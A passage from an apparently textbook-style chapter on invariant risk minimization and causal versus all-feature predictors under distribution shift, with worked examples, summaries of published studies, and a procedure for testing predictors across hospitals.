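over Φ and w, on the condition that in every training environment e, no other rule applied to Φ has a smaller risk than w. The problem has two levels because checking one candidate Φ means solving a separate regression in each environment. With squared loss and no restriction on w, the condition requires the average label at each value of Φ(X) to be the same in all environments.

In the earlier effect example with a = 1 and two environments, X1 and the label's noise ε both have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A Φ that keeps only X1 meets the condition because the regression on X1 alone has the same weight in both environments. Keeping both features violates it, since the regression weights then differ between environments.

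### From the condition to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues show why it works badly to simplify the problem by penalizing the distance between w and each environment's best rule. Let Φ multiply X2 by a number c, and let w = (1, 0). At c = 0, X2 disappears and the penalty is zero. At c = 0.01, least squares in the environment with variance 10 gives the second variable a weight of 91 to offset its small scale, so the penalty exceeds 8,000. At c = 100, the penalty is only 0.83. The penalty would therefore rise sharply as an algorithm gradually reduced c toward the right answer, c = 0.

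They avoid the wall by measuring how far w is from satisfying the least-squares equations, which involves no matrix inverse. In the same environment this penalty is 100c², which falls smoothly to zero. One loophole remains, since shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty as small as one likes. They close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ itself is the predictor. For a linear rule with weights v, the practical method, IRMv1, minimizes

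Σ_e { R_e(v) + λ [d/dt R_e(tv) at t = 1]² }.

The derivative is −2E_e[(Y − vᵀX)vᵀX]. It is zero when the prediction is uncorrelated with its own error, which means that multiplying all predictions by a constant would not improve them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that a linear rule is an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when this derivative is zero in every environment.

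IRMv1 imposes a weak requirement because it allows mixtures of features. It sets a single condition per environment, whereas the EILLS penalty of Fan and colleagues requires the error to be uncorrelated with every feature that the rule uses.

### Solving the effect example

Write σ² for the shared variance of X1 and ε. The prediction v1X1 + v2X2 is uncorrelated with its error when

σ²(v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0.

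This has to hold for σ² = 10 and for σ² = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the bracket must be zero, and then v2² must be zero. With v2 = 0 the bracket becomes v1² − v1, so v1 is 0 or 1. The rule (0, 0) has risks of 20 and 40, while (1, 0) has risks of 10 and 20, so the fit term selects (1, 0), the causal predictor.

The penalty is also not convex. A convex function that is never negative and is zero at two points must be zero everywhere between them, but halfway between the two solutions, at (0.5, 0), the derivatives are −5 and −10, and their squares add up to 125. Gradient descent may therefore end in different places depending on where it starts. The 2025 hardness proof by Gu and colleagues does not establish how hard IRM is, because it concerns choosing subsets of features, whereas IRM can combine features freely.

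Each condition describes an ellipse in the plane of v1 and v2. Every such ellipse passes through the origin, and these two are tangent at (1, 0). Near that point, a small weight v2 on X2 lowers the total risk in proportion to v2, while the penalty can rise as slowly as v2⁴. With exact variances and covariances and λ = 1,000,000, IRMv1 still gives X2 a weight of about 0.026, and making λ a thousand times larger reduces that weight only tenfold.

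### How many environments the theorem needs

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues covers their model with mixed features, in which the label's noise is independent of the causes Z1. Suppose there are d recorded features and Φ is a linear map of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of them. If there are at least

d − r + d/r

training environments and they lie in "linear general position", then a predictor built on Φ is invariant across the training environments exactly when it is invariant across all environments.

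Half the gradient of the risk at v in environment e is Σ_e v − ρ_e. If v is an invariant predictor built on Φ, then Φ maps this vector to zero in each training environment. The vectors that Φ maps to zero form a space of only d − r dimensions. General position means that, for every v except the causal weights, the vectors Σ_e v − ρ_e from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions, so no such v can be an invariant predictor built on Φ.

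With 20 features, ten of them causes, a representation of rank 10 needs 12 environments, and a representation of rank 1 needs 39. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason, and note that two environments often suffice in practice. The effect example never reaches general position, because Σ_e v − ρ_e at v = 0 points in the same direction for every σ². Two environments still suffice there, because the only extra solution is the zero rule, which the fit term excludes.

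Their simulations also used far fewer environments than the theorem requires. X1 and X2 had ten dimensions each, and each experiment drew 1,000 samples from three environments, with e = 0.2, 2 and 5. The value of e set the standard deviation of the noise in either the label or X2. In some versions, the method received only a scrambled mixture of the features. They chose λ by validation on the e = 5 environment.

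IRM estimated the causal weights and the zero weights on X2 more accurately than least squares and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions. In most versions, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of least squares. Invariant causal prediction rejected most features, so its errors were small on X2 but large on the causes. In four of the versions, a ten-dimensional hidden confounder affected X1, X2 and the label. The theorem excludes the effect on X1 because it makes the label's noise depend on the causes. IRM still did well in these four versions, though no proof explains why.

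### Too few environments

With fewer environments, IRM can select a rule that uses effects. Suppose the effect example has a second effect, so that X2 := Y + ζ₂ and X3 := Y + ζ₃, and the variances of X1 and ε remain 10. The variances of ζ₂ and ζ₃ are 1 and 3 in environment A, and 3 and 1 in environment B. Neither effect has a stable relation to the label, but their average does, because its noise has variance 1 in both environments. Weights of 1/11 on X1 and 10/11 on the average satisfy the IRM condition with an error of 0.91, so IRM selects this rule over the causal predictor, whose error is 10. If an intervention later sets X2 to 10, the rule's error rises to about 26.

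Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this problem occurs generally in a classification model. The label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features have mean yμ_c in every environment, while the d_e environmental features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment. Both kinds of feature are Gaussian given the label, and the method receives a linear mixture of them. Under mild conditions, if there are more than d_e environments, every non-trivial solution of the IRM condition ignores the environmental features. If there are d_e or fewer and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some solution uses the environmental features and has a lower risk than the best rule based on the invariant features alone.

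To build such a solution when there are d_e environments, they look for a unit vector p for which the ratio pᵀμ_e/σ_e² is the same in every training environment. The best weight on pᵀz_e, where z_e holds the environmental features, is twice this ratio, so it is also the same in every training environment.

For example, let two environmental features have means (2, 1) in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with variance 1, and let one invariant feature have mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of the environmental features predicts the label equally well in both environments. If both labels are equally common, the invariant feature alone misclassifies 16 per cent of cases, and adding the sum reduces this to 1 per cent. In a new environment with means (−2, −1), the rule that uses both the invariant feature and the sum misclassifies 93 per cent of cases.

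Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that, although Theorem 9 requires fewer environments when Φ has high rank, nothing in IRM's objective favours a high rank. For nonlinear representations, they construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because few training cases fall outside the region near the training data, but almost all cases from a sufficiently different environment do. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that this construction relies on environments that barely overlap.

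Kamath and colleagues also partly address the worry about how many environments are needed. If the features and label take finitely many values, and their probabilities vary analytically (roughly, very smoothly) with an underlying parameter, then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. This holds for the original two-level problem, in which w may be any function. Their proof for the version in which w can only rescale the prediction needs infinitely many environments.

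### When the penalty accepts the wrong rule

The difference between the two versions matters even in a very small example. Kamath and colleagues let the label be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature X1 is the label with its sign flipped at random 10 per cent of the time in every environment. Feature X2 is the label with its sign flipped at random 20 per cent of the time in one training environment, 25 per cent in the other, and 90 per cent in the test environment.

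| Rule | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Loss in training | Loss in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, any w allowed | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, w only rescales | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report the losses as half the mean squared error. The least-squares weights imply a test loss of 0.30 rather than the reported value, but this does not change the order. The rescaling version relies on X2 more than least squares does. As the penalty weight λ grows, IRMv1 moves from the least-squares rule to this worse one, which increases the weight on the unstable feature.

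More environments of the same kind do not help. Let b be the covariance of X2 with the label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training. The prediction is uncorrelated with its error when

v1² + v2² − 0.8v1 + b·v2(1.6v1 − 1) = 0.

With v1 = 0.625 and v2 = 0.33, the terms without b cancel and the last bracket is zero, so the condition holds for every b. IRM with an unrestricted w excludes this predictor because its prediction takes only four values, and the average label at each value changes with the environment.

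In a linear Gaussian model, even that safeguard fails. Let X1 have variance 1, Y := 0.8X1 + ε with Var(ε) = 0.36, and X2 := bY + ζ with Var(ζ) = 1 − b². The variances and covariances are the same as before, so the same rule satisfies the condition. Because the variables are Gaussian, the average label at any value of the prediction equals that value in every environment, so the rule also solves the original two-level condition. IRM itself then selects the rule over the causal predictor, since the rule's mean squared errors in training are 0.30 and 0.33 and the causal predictor's is 0.36. When b = −0.8, however, the rule's error is 0.76.

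Theorem 9 does not apply here because these environments are not in general position, no matter how many there are. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such failures have measure zero among all possible covariance matrices, but real environments may vary in just this restricted way. One environment with extra noise in X2 and the same b would exclude the bad rule, because the noise would make the predictions more variable without making them follow the label more closely.

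Even when IRM finds only truly invariant rules, it may choose the wrong one. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the average label is 0.3X1 given X1 alone and 0.3X2 given X2 alone in every environment, and no invariant rule uses both features. The variance of X1 is fixed, while that of X2 changes between environments. If X2 varies more than X1 in training, it predicts better there and IRM selects it. But X2 is little help in predicting the label in environments where it hardly varies, so X1 has the smaller worst-case risk.

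### Estimating the rule from a sample

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples. They minimize the pooled risk among linear rules whose average squared derivative is at most τ/2, for a chosen tolerance τ. The list of candidates is finite and contains the causal predictor but no rule too close to zero, the data are bounded, the label's noise has the same variance everywhere, and the environments satisfy a stronger form of general position. Let K be the number of candidates and L a bound on the derivative of the loss for a single case. With more than

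(16L⁴/τ²) log(2K/δ)

observations, the squared distance between the chosen weights and the causal ones is at most τ, with probability at least 1 − δ. They corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof.

Halving the distance therefore takes sixteen times as much data. The rate matches the one they derive for least squares under covariate shift, where both methods find the right rule and neither has a clear advantage. The constants are too large for the guarantee to be useful in planning a study. With L = 10, a thousand candidates and a 5 per cent chance of failure, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 17 billion observations.

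Imposing the invariance condition exactly on a sample is risky. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate small departures from invariance, but the effect example is very sensitive to them because its two ellipses touch without crossing at the causal predictor. With 1,000 observations, the sample covariance of X1 and ε in the noisier environment has a standard error of 0.63. If this covariance is −0.5 instead of 0 and all other sample moments are exact, the best rule that satisfies both conditions is (0.69, 0.50). If it is +0.5, only the zero rule satisfies both.

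Kamath and colleagues obtain a similar result with three environments that share a flip rate of 25 per cent for X1. Changing the flip rates by at most half a percentage point makes IRM return the zero rule. They suggest letting λ grow with the sample size, but slowly enough that the penalty does not force the rule to fit sampling error.

### Adding an information bottleneck

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja and colleagues address some of these failures with a method called IB-IRM. It considers the invariant predictors whose average risk is below a threshold and chooses the one whose output has the least entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. In practice, they add the variance of the predictions to the IRMv1 objective as a second penalty.

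This helps mainly in classification problems where the causal features contain everything that the inputs reveal about the label. Many rules can then satisfy the invariance condition, and the entropy term removes those that carry needless information. For linear regression with informative effect-like features, they prove that IB-IRM and plain IRM both succeed with more than 2d environments in general position, while the entropy term fails without the invariance condition.

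The bottleneck therefore does not reduce the number of environments that the theory requires. For an invariant linear rule, the variance of the predictions equals the label's variance minus the risk, so minimizing that variance gives the worst fit that the threshold allows. In the Gaussian example above, a threshold of 0.4 selects the causal predictor, but a threshold of 0.7 selects weights of 0.625 and −0.33, which also satisfy the condition for every b. To set the threshold, the user would need to know roughly the causal predictor's risk.

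Their experiments are consistent with this division. On a linear regression task with three environments, the mean squared error was 13.4 for ordinary training, 11.2 for IRM, 11.7 for IB-IRM, and 10.4 for a model trained on data with the unstable correlations removed. On a classification task with fully informative causes, IRM misclassified 45 per cent of cases and IB-IRM none. With six environments, however, IB-IRM's error on that task rose to 43 per cent, while training with the entropy term but without the invariance penalty gave an error of 2 per cent.

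### A game between environments

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, replace the penalty with a game. Each environment has its own rule, and the predictor is the average of these rules. Training updates one environment's rule at a time to reduce the predictor's risk on that environment's data. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment's risk can be reduced by changing its rule alone. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria give exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of permitted rules are also permitted. They do not prove that updating the rules in turn leads to an equilibrium.

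*Linear Regression Games* applies the idea to two environments and the two-equation model, and uses the sum of the two weight vectors as the predictor. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the environments' least-squares weights differ, the game on the original features has no equilibrium, because each environment's update keeps undoing the other's. They therefore keep every weight between −B and B, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

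In the confounder example with θ = 1, suppose the infection's effect η on severity is 1 in environment A and 0.6 in environment B. The least-squares weights on the marker are then 0.5 and 0.3. If each environment's weight must stay between −2 and 2 (the bound B = 2), environment A first sets its weight to 0.5. Environment B sets its weight to −0.2 to bring the sum to 0.3, A moves to 0.7 to bring the sum back to 0.5, B moves to −0.4, and so on. When A reaches the limit of 2, B settles at −1.7, and the sum stays at 0.3. If η were −1 in environment B, its least-squares weight would be −0.5. The two weights would then end at 2 and −2, so the marker's total weight would be 0.

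By their Theorem 2, the game gives a feature zero weight if its least-squares weights in the two environments have opposite signs, and keeps the smaller weight in absolute value if they have the same sign. The theorem requires that the least-squares weights lie within the limits and that any feature whose weight differs between environments is uncorrelated with all other features. The risk then splits into a separate term for each such feature. Under the same conditions, the players reach the equilibrium by taking turns, and each turn is an ordinary convex regression.

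For models with confounders only, they prove that the game's weights are closer to (γ, 0) than those of pooled least squares, except when the two environments are pooled in certain special proportions. In the example, pooled least squares with equal shares gives the marker a weight of 0.4, and the game gives it 0.3. With either weight, however, the worst-case risk is infinite if interventions can set the marker to any value.

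Ahuja and colleagues also tried the game on the small simulation in which pooling failed, with one cause, one effect and label noise of standard deviation 0.2 or 2. The target coefficients are (1, 0).

| Method | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | Squared distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IRM | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Game with limit 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
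| Invariant causal prediction | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Raising the limit to 5 hardly changed the result, but replacing the limit with a penalty on large weights gave almost the same answer as least squares. With five causes and five effect-like features, the game was the best or close to the best method in all four settings once there were more than 400 samples.

The game succeeded in the two-feature example because the effect was nearly useless in the quiet environment, where the causes already predicted the label very well. If the effect depends on the label with a weight of 1, which fits the pooled weights, least squares in that environment alone gives weights of 0.96 and 0.04, almost exactly what the game returned. In the effect example with variances 10 and 20, the game ends at the least-squares weights of the less noisy environment, which are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect, while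 IRM's exact conditions lead to (1, 0).

The proofs do not cover that test, because they leave out effects of the label. An effect is correlated with the label's causes, so the risk no longer splits by feature. The comparison with pooled least squares also requires the matrix Θ of confounder weights to be orthogonal in each environment. This means there must be as many confounders as effect-like features, and the confounders cannot make any two of these features correlated. An infection that raised two blood markers would violate this requirement.

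## Checking the theory on measured data

We derived almost every error so far from equations in which we decide what an intervention changes. We can use real measurements to check whether predictors that use effect-like features fail there too. The datasets differ in how much we know about what changed. Experimenters control every change in a set of coloured digits, and nearly every change in a light tunnel. When biologists delete a gene, they know the target but not all the side effects. Nobody knows exactly how workers in New England differ from other American workers.

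### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour predicted the label in training but was misleading in the test. Ahuja and colleagues added three versions of this dataset in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. The label indicates whether the digit is 5 or more. Each half of the usual training images forms an environment, and the usual test images form a third.

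The versions differ in how an image gets its colour:

- **Anti-causal:** A random process flips a quarter of the labels, and the colour follows the resulting label.
- **Confounded:** This is the version from the earlier discussion of sample size, in which the colour shows whether a flip occurred. The flip is the hidden confounder, because it affects both label and colour.
- **Mixed:** Each image follows the anti-causal rule with probability 0.8 and the confounded rule otherwise.
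- **Covariate shift:** There are no flips. The colour is random, but an image is more likely to enter the training data if its colour matches its label.

In the first three versions, the colour does not follow its rule in 10 per cent of images in one training environment, 20 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test environment. In the covariate-shift version, colour and label disagree at the same rates. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified, next to the error of an ideal classifier that uses only the digit's shape.

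| Version | Ordinary training, 1,000 images | Ordinary training, 60,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47 | 8 | 43 | 10 | about 0 |
| Confounded | 65 | 68 | 66 | 45 | 25 |
| Anti-causal | 78 | 72 | 77 | 33 | 25 |
| Mixed | 65 | 60 | 67 | 33 | 25 |

In the covariate-shift version, the shape determines the label, so the colour adds no information once the shape is known. Networks trained on 1,000 images still relied on colour, but with more data they stopped doing so, and neither IRM nor ordinary training had a clear advantage. In the other versions, ordinary training did badly even with more data. IRM did about as badly with 5,000 images, and clearly better only with 10,000 or more.

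IRM's error of 45 per cent in the confounded version is only slightly better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that confounding may require more data. The design may also contribute, because colour alone carries almost no information about the label in this version. Colour helps a network only if it learns to reverse its shape-based prediction whenever the colour indicates a flip. That rule has an error of 15 per cent in training and 90 per cent in the test. The linear confounder example is simpler because the marker alone correlates with severity.

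The experiment favoured IRM in one respect. Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of its penalty by validation on the training environments, but only from four large values. If they had used the same validation to choose between IRM and ordinary training, they would probably have chosen ordinary training, because rules that use the colour have a lower error in those environments.

Confounding did much less harm in a simulated regression with ten features. With 50 observations, the squared distance from the ideal weights was 1.48 for ordinary regression and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 observations, the distance was 0.07 for both, because this confounder biased ordinary regression only slightly.

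### A light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues tested predictors on a physical, computer-controlled tunnel with a coloured lamp, polarizing filters and three pairs of light sensors. Each pair measures infrared and visible light. The label indicates whether the first pair's infrared reading exceeds 12,500. The seven features are the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the readings of the second and third sensor pairs.

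The lamp settings cause the label. To make the third pair's readings effects of the label, Kühne and colleagues measured twice. The first measurement determined the label. They then adjusted a small infrared light above the third pair and the angle of a filter in front of it according to the label, and measured again. They made no such adjustment in one of the three training environments and used different adjustment strengths in the other two. The third infrared reading predicted the label very well in training.

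After training, an opponent chose a new environment to make the average prediction as low as possible. Some of the 49 candidates reversed the adjustment, so that the infrared light was brighter for a negative label. The opponent could choose only from the 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 candidates closest to a reference environment.

The opponent strongly affected only the predictor that used all seven features. This predictor had the largest error when the opponent had a wide choice of candidates. Even the widest choice, the 24 closest candidates, included only the mildest reversals.

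The causal predictor, which used only the lamp settings, was not the best choice either, because adding the second sensor pair lowered the error in the reference environment. Kühne and colleagues first derived a causal graph from the published description of the tunnel. Under that graph, those sensors should add nothing to the prediction once the lamp settings are known, but tests on the training data rejected this conditional independence in most cases. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden confounder, such as background light that reaches all the sensors.

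The stable blanket (the label's causes and its undisturbed effects) contains only the lamp settings if the suspected confounder is absent. If the confounder is present, the second sensor pair, which no intervention disturbs, is also worth keeping, and the extended version of the stable blanket includes that pair.

Stabilized classification found this larger set without using a graph. It averages the models for all feature subsets that pass an invariance test and predict well. The only subset that passed was the lamp settings with the second sensor pair. When the opponent had at least five candidates, this predictor tied for the lowest error with a model that was given the same features directly.

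The experiment by Kühne and colleagues shows that the theory can work with real sensors, nonlinear relations and an incomplete graph. It cannot show how often links like the one between the label and the third sensor pair change in ordinary data, because the researchers programmed that link themselves.

### Gene deletions

Deleting a gene is an intervention, so deleting gene X should change the activity of gene Y only if X influences Y. Researchers can therefore use a method to identify likely causes from one part of the data, then check them against deletions in the other part.

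Deleting gene X may affect Y only through other genes, so a change in Y does not prove that X is a parent of Y. Another gene may also compensate for the loss of X and hide a real influence on Y.

Researchers can use gene-deletion data to test both predictions and lists of causes. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2015) used such data to test a method that predicts from an invariant subset of features. They also give examples in which the tasks differ so much that this method predicts better than pooled training on average as well as in the worst case.

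A robust predictor may not have a lower average error than least squares on real gene data. In the single-cell data of Berarducci and colleagues, least squares usually had a lower error than their robust predictor when there was plenty of training data.

### Sixteen tasks in which all features won

The main evidence against using only causal features comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which compares predictors on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has training domains and a new domain, such as a different region or group of people.

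Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may also respond to the label, and features that plausibly affect it. In five tasks, they also identified anti-causal features.

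| Task | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | people without a high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Hypertension | overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Diabetes | other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |

For each set of features, they tuned many kinds of model on the training domains, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and more than 460,000 for robustness checks.

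The models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain in all 16 tasks, within error bars. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in every task. For diabetes, accuracy in the new domain was close to 83 per cent with any set of features, while for income it ranged from roughly 60 to 80 per cent depending on the set.

Causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the new domain either. In seven tasks, the models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than those with causal features. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they simply predicted the majority label.

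The results for anti-causal features are the most surprising given the theory. Used alone, these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain for all five tasks.

Automatic methods for finding invariance did not help. IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could compare them. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect. A third algorithm, tried on a smaller sample in Nastl and Hardt's appendix, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

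These results count against the common advice to use causal features whenever the domain changes, but they do not refute the proofs about worst-case risk. Each task has only one new domain, and a predictor with the smallest worst-case risk can still do worse than another predictor there. Nastl and Hardt say they are challenging how realistic the assumptions are, not the theory.

### Possible explanations

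Least squares tolerated moderate changes in the effect example. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations with shifts of up to 10 units in the label, the features or the confounders. Using all features was best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

The choice of domains may also favour the full predictor. The hypertension task trains on people of lower weight and tests on overweight and obese people. Obesity is arguably a cause of hypertension, so this resembles covariate shift. Nastl and Hardt similarly explain that the best classifier stays the same if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, but the best classifier can change if they also depend on the label.

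However, mild changes in the effect-like features cannot be the whole explanation. In the two-equation model, such changes do not change the causal predictor's error, but many of the causal models lost accuracy in the new domain. Part of the loss may come from changes in how common each label is. In seven tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the majority label, and the accuracy of such a model falls when that label becomes less common.

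**Missing causes.** The causal features for income are age, sex, race and place of birth. This set excludes education, occupation and working hours because income may also influence them. The success of the larger arguably causal set suggests that the strict set omitted useful causes. Causes measured with a lot of noise are also partly missing.

A hidden cause can produce both main findings at once. In the confounder example, suppose the infection becomes more common and its mean rises by δ. The causal predictor's error rises from 2 to 2 + δ², while the full least-squares predictor's error rises only from 1.5 to 1.5 + δ²/4, because the marker rises with the infection. The full predictor then has both the lower error and the smaller increase. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also attributes distribution shift to confounding.

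The features that helped in the new domains fit this explanation. Marital status and employer-provided insurance improved the prediction of income, and Nastl and Hardt suggest that these features reflect a person's social and economic circumstances. Knowing the patient's hospital helped predict sepsis, perhaps because hospitals serve populations with different risks.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassifying one feature could explain their results. They removed each causal feature in turn and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, except in two tasks with thousands of features. Almost none of the resulting predictors did better in the new domain than the predictor using all features. A single misclassified feature is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several errors at once could still matter.

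In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that either the classification of features as causal or the assumption of no confounding must be wrong. They re-examined three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full predictors: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the features classed as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth for income, changed the most in their relation to the label. Many of the other features changed little or not at all, so it is unsurprising that using them helped.

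They also criticize Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before using them. Such a check is useful, but the stable features it selects need not be causes. The check must also use only the training domains, because otherwise the new domain is no longer an independent test.

**Changes in the label's own mechanism.** Race may be correctly classified as a cause of income and still have an effect that differs between regions, for example because discrimination is stronger in some places. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect this kind of variation. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California. Effects of the label can remain useful when a cause's weight changes, as X3 did in the earlier example.

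The simulation of Machlanski and colleagues illustrates a change of this kind, although they present it as a change in non-causal features. They generate the label as

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r holds the other features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. If x and the entries of r are independent and all variances are 1, the rule that uses x alone has an error of 1 + ‖b‖² in both cases. The error of the full rule rises from 1 to 1 + 4‖b‖². This shows how harmful a reversal can be. But if we read the formula as a structural equation, r is a cause of y, and changing s changes the label's mechanism. The theory of the causal predictor does not cover such a change.

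One of the 16 tasks is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The skill that the question tests is clearly a cause, yet removing it from the inputs improved accuracy in new schools. The mix of skills differs considerably between the training and test schools, so the effect of a skill may have changed, or the models may have seen too few examples of some skills. Refitting the model with plenty of labelled data from the new schools could distinguish these explanations.

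Labelled data from the new domain can also show whether the shifts were mild, because if they were, the full model's old coefficients would still be nearly right. Adding other recorded features to the model can reveal causes it left out. But a change in an unrecorded cause can look exactly like a change in the label's mechanism. If the clinic records only smoking and severity, a one-unit rise in average infection has the same effect on the data as a new condition that adds one unit to everyone's severity.

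### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

Many benchmarks cannot show an advantage for causal predictors because models that do better in training also do better in the test, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) shows that this pattern is weak or absent in benchmarks where the misleading correlations reverse between training and test.

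The effect example can produce either pattern. Three rules put weight 1 − w on X1 and w on X2, with a different w for each. The first is the causal predictor and the last is least squares. In training, the label affects X2 with weight a = 1.

| Weight w on X2 | Error in training | Error if a = 0.8 | Error if a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.95 | 32.8 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 70.3 |

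If a falls to 0.8, the rules rank the same as in training, so choosing the one with the lowest training error works well. If a falls to −1, the ranking is exactly reversed. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, as in the first case, the same features were best in the training domains and in the new one, so their models had little to gain from robustness.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark for causal methods needs correlations that reverse or become much noisier in the test data. The coloured digits have this property by design. Such benchmarks test whether a method handles reversals but don't measure how often reversals happen in practice. Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They name promising cases, such as predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

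### A test procedure

Suppose that a clinic has records from several hospitals and must choose between a causal predictor and one that uses all features.

1. **Hold out whole hospitals.** Instead of splitting the patients at random, leave out one hospital at a time, and do all the tuning on the others. Record the largest error as well as the average. If new equipment is the main concern, hold out hospitals with different equipment, because a split by region may not test this.

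2. **Compare several predictors.** Fit one model with the causes, one that adds the effects believed to be safe, and one with all features. Include a constant prediction, which shows how much of a change in error comes from the label's distribution. Also refit the full model on part of the held-out hospital's data and test it on the rest, to see how well the features could predict there.

3. **Perturb the suspect features.** Add a shift to an effect-like feature in the test data and recompute the error. Least squares loses its advantage over the causal predictor at a shift of 3.3 units in the effect example and 1.4 units in the confounder example. In both cases this is no more than one standard deviation of X2. People who know the equipment can judge whether such a shift is plausible. Do not perturb the causes in this way, because changing a patient's recorded smoking without changing the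 severity breaks the label's equation. When perturbing the cough, also change anything that depends on it, such as lost sleep.

4. **Compare coefficients across hospitals.** Fit each model separately in each hospital and check whether the coefficients differ by more than sampling error. In the effect example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the difference between the weights on X2 is almost four standard errors with 1,000 patients per hospital, but only slightly more than one with 100. Ahuja and colleagues also regard strong disagreement between models from different environments as a warning sign, provided that the environments contain similar cases. Models trained on photographs of birds and on sketches of birds could disagree simply because the images have so little in common.

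The combined results suggest what to do next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The full predictor wins and its coefficients hardly differ | covariate shift or mild changes | use it if step 3 shows no plausible shift that would make it worse |
| The causal predictor's error is steady but the full predictor's rises | an effect-like feature has changed | remove that feature or reduce its weight, for example with anchor regression |
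| Both errors rise, but the full predictor's rises less | a hidden cause or the label's mechanism has changed, or the cases are harder | collect labelled cases from the new hospital and refit |
| The causal predictor's own coefficients differ | a confounded cause, or a change in the label's mechanism | do not rely on the worst-case guarantee for stable causal weights |

If a cough suppressant is not yet on sale, no hospital has records of its effect, so the clinic has to rely on the perturbations in step 3 and on what its doctors know about the drug.
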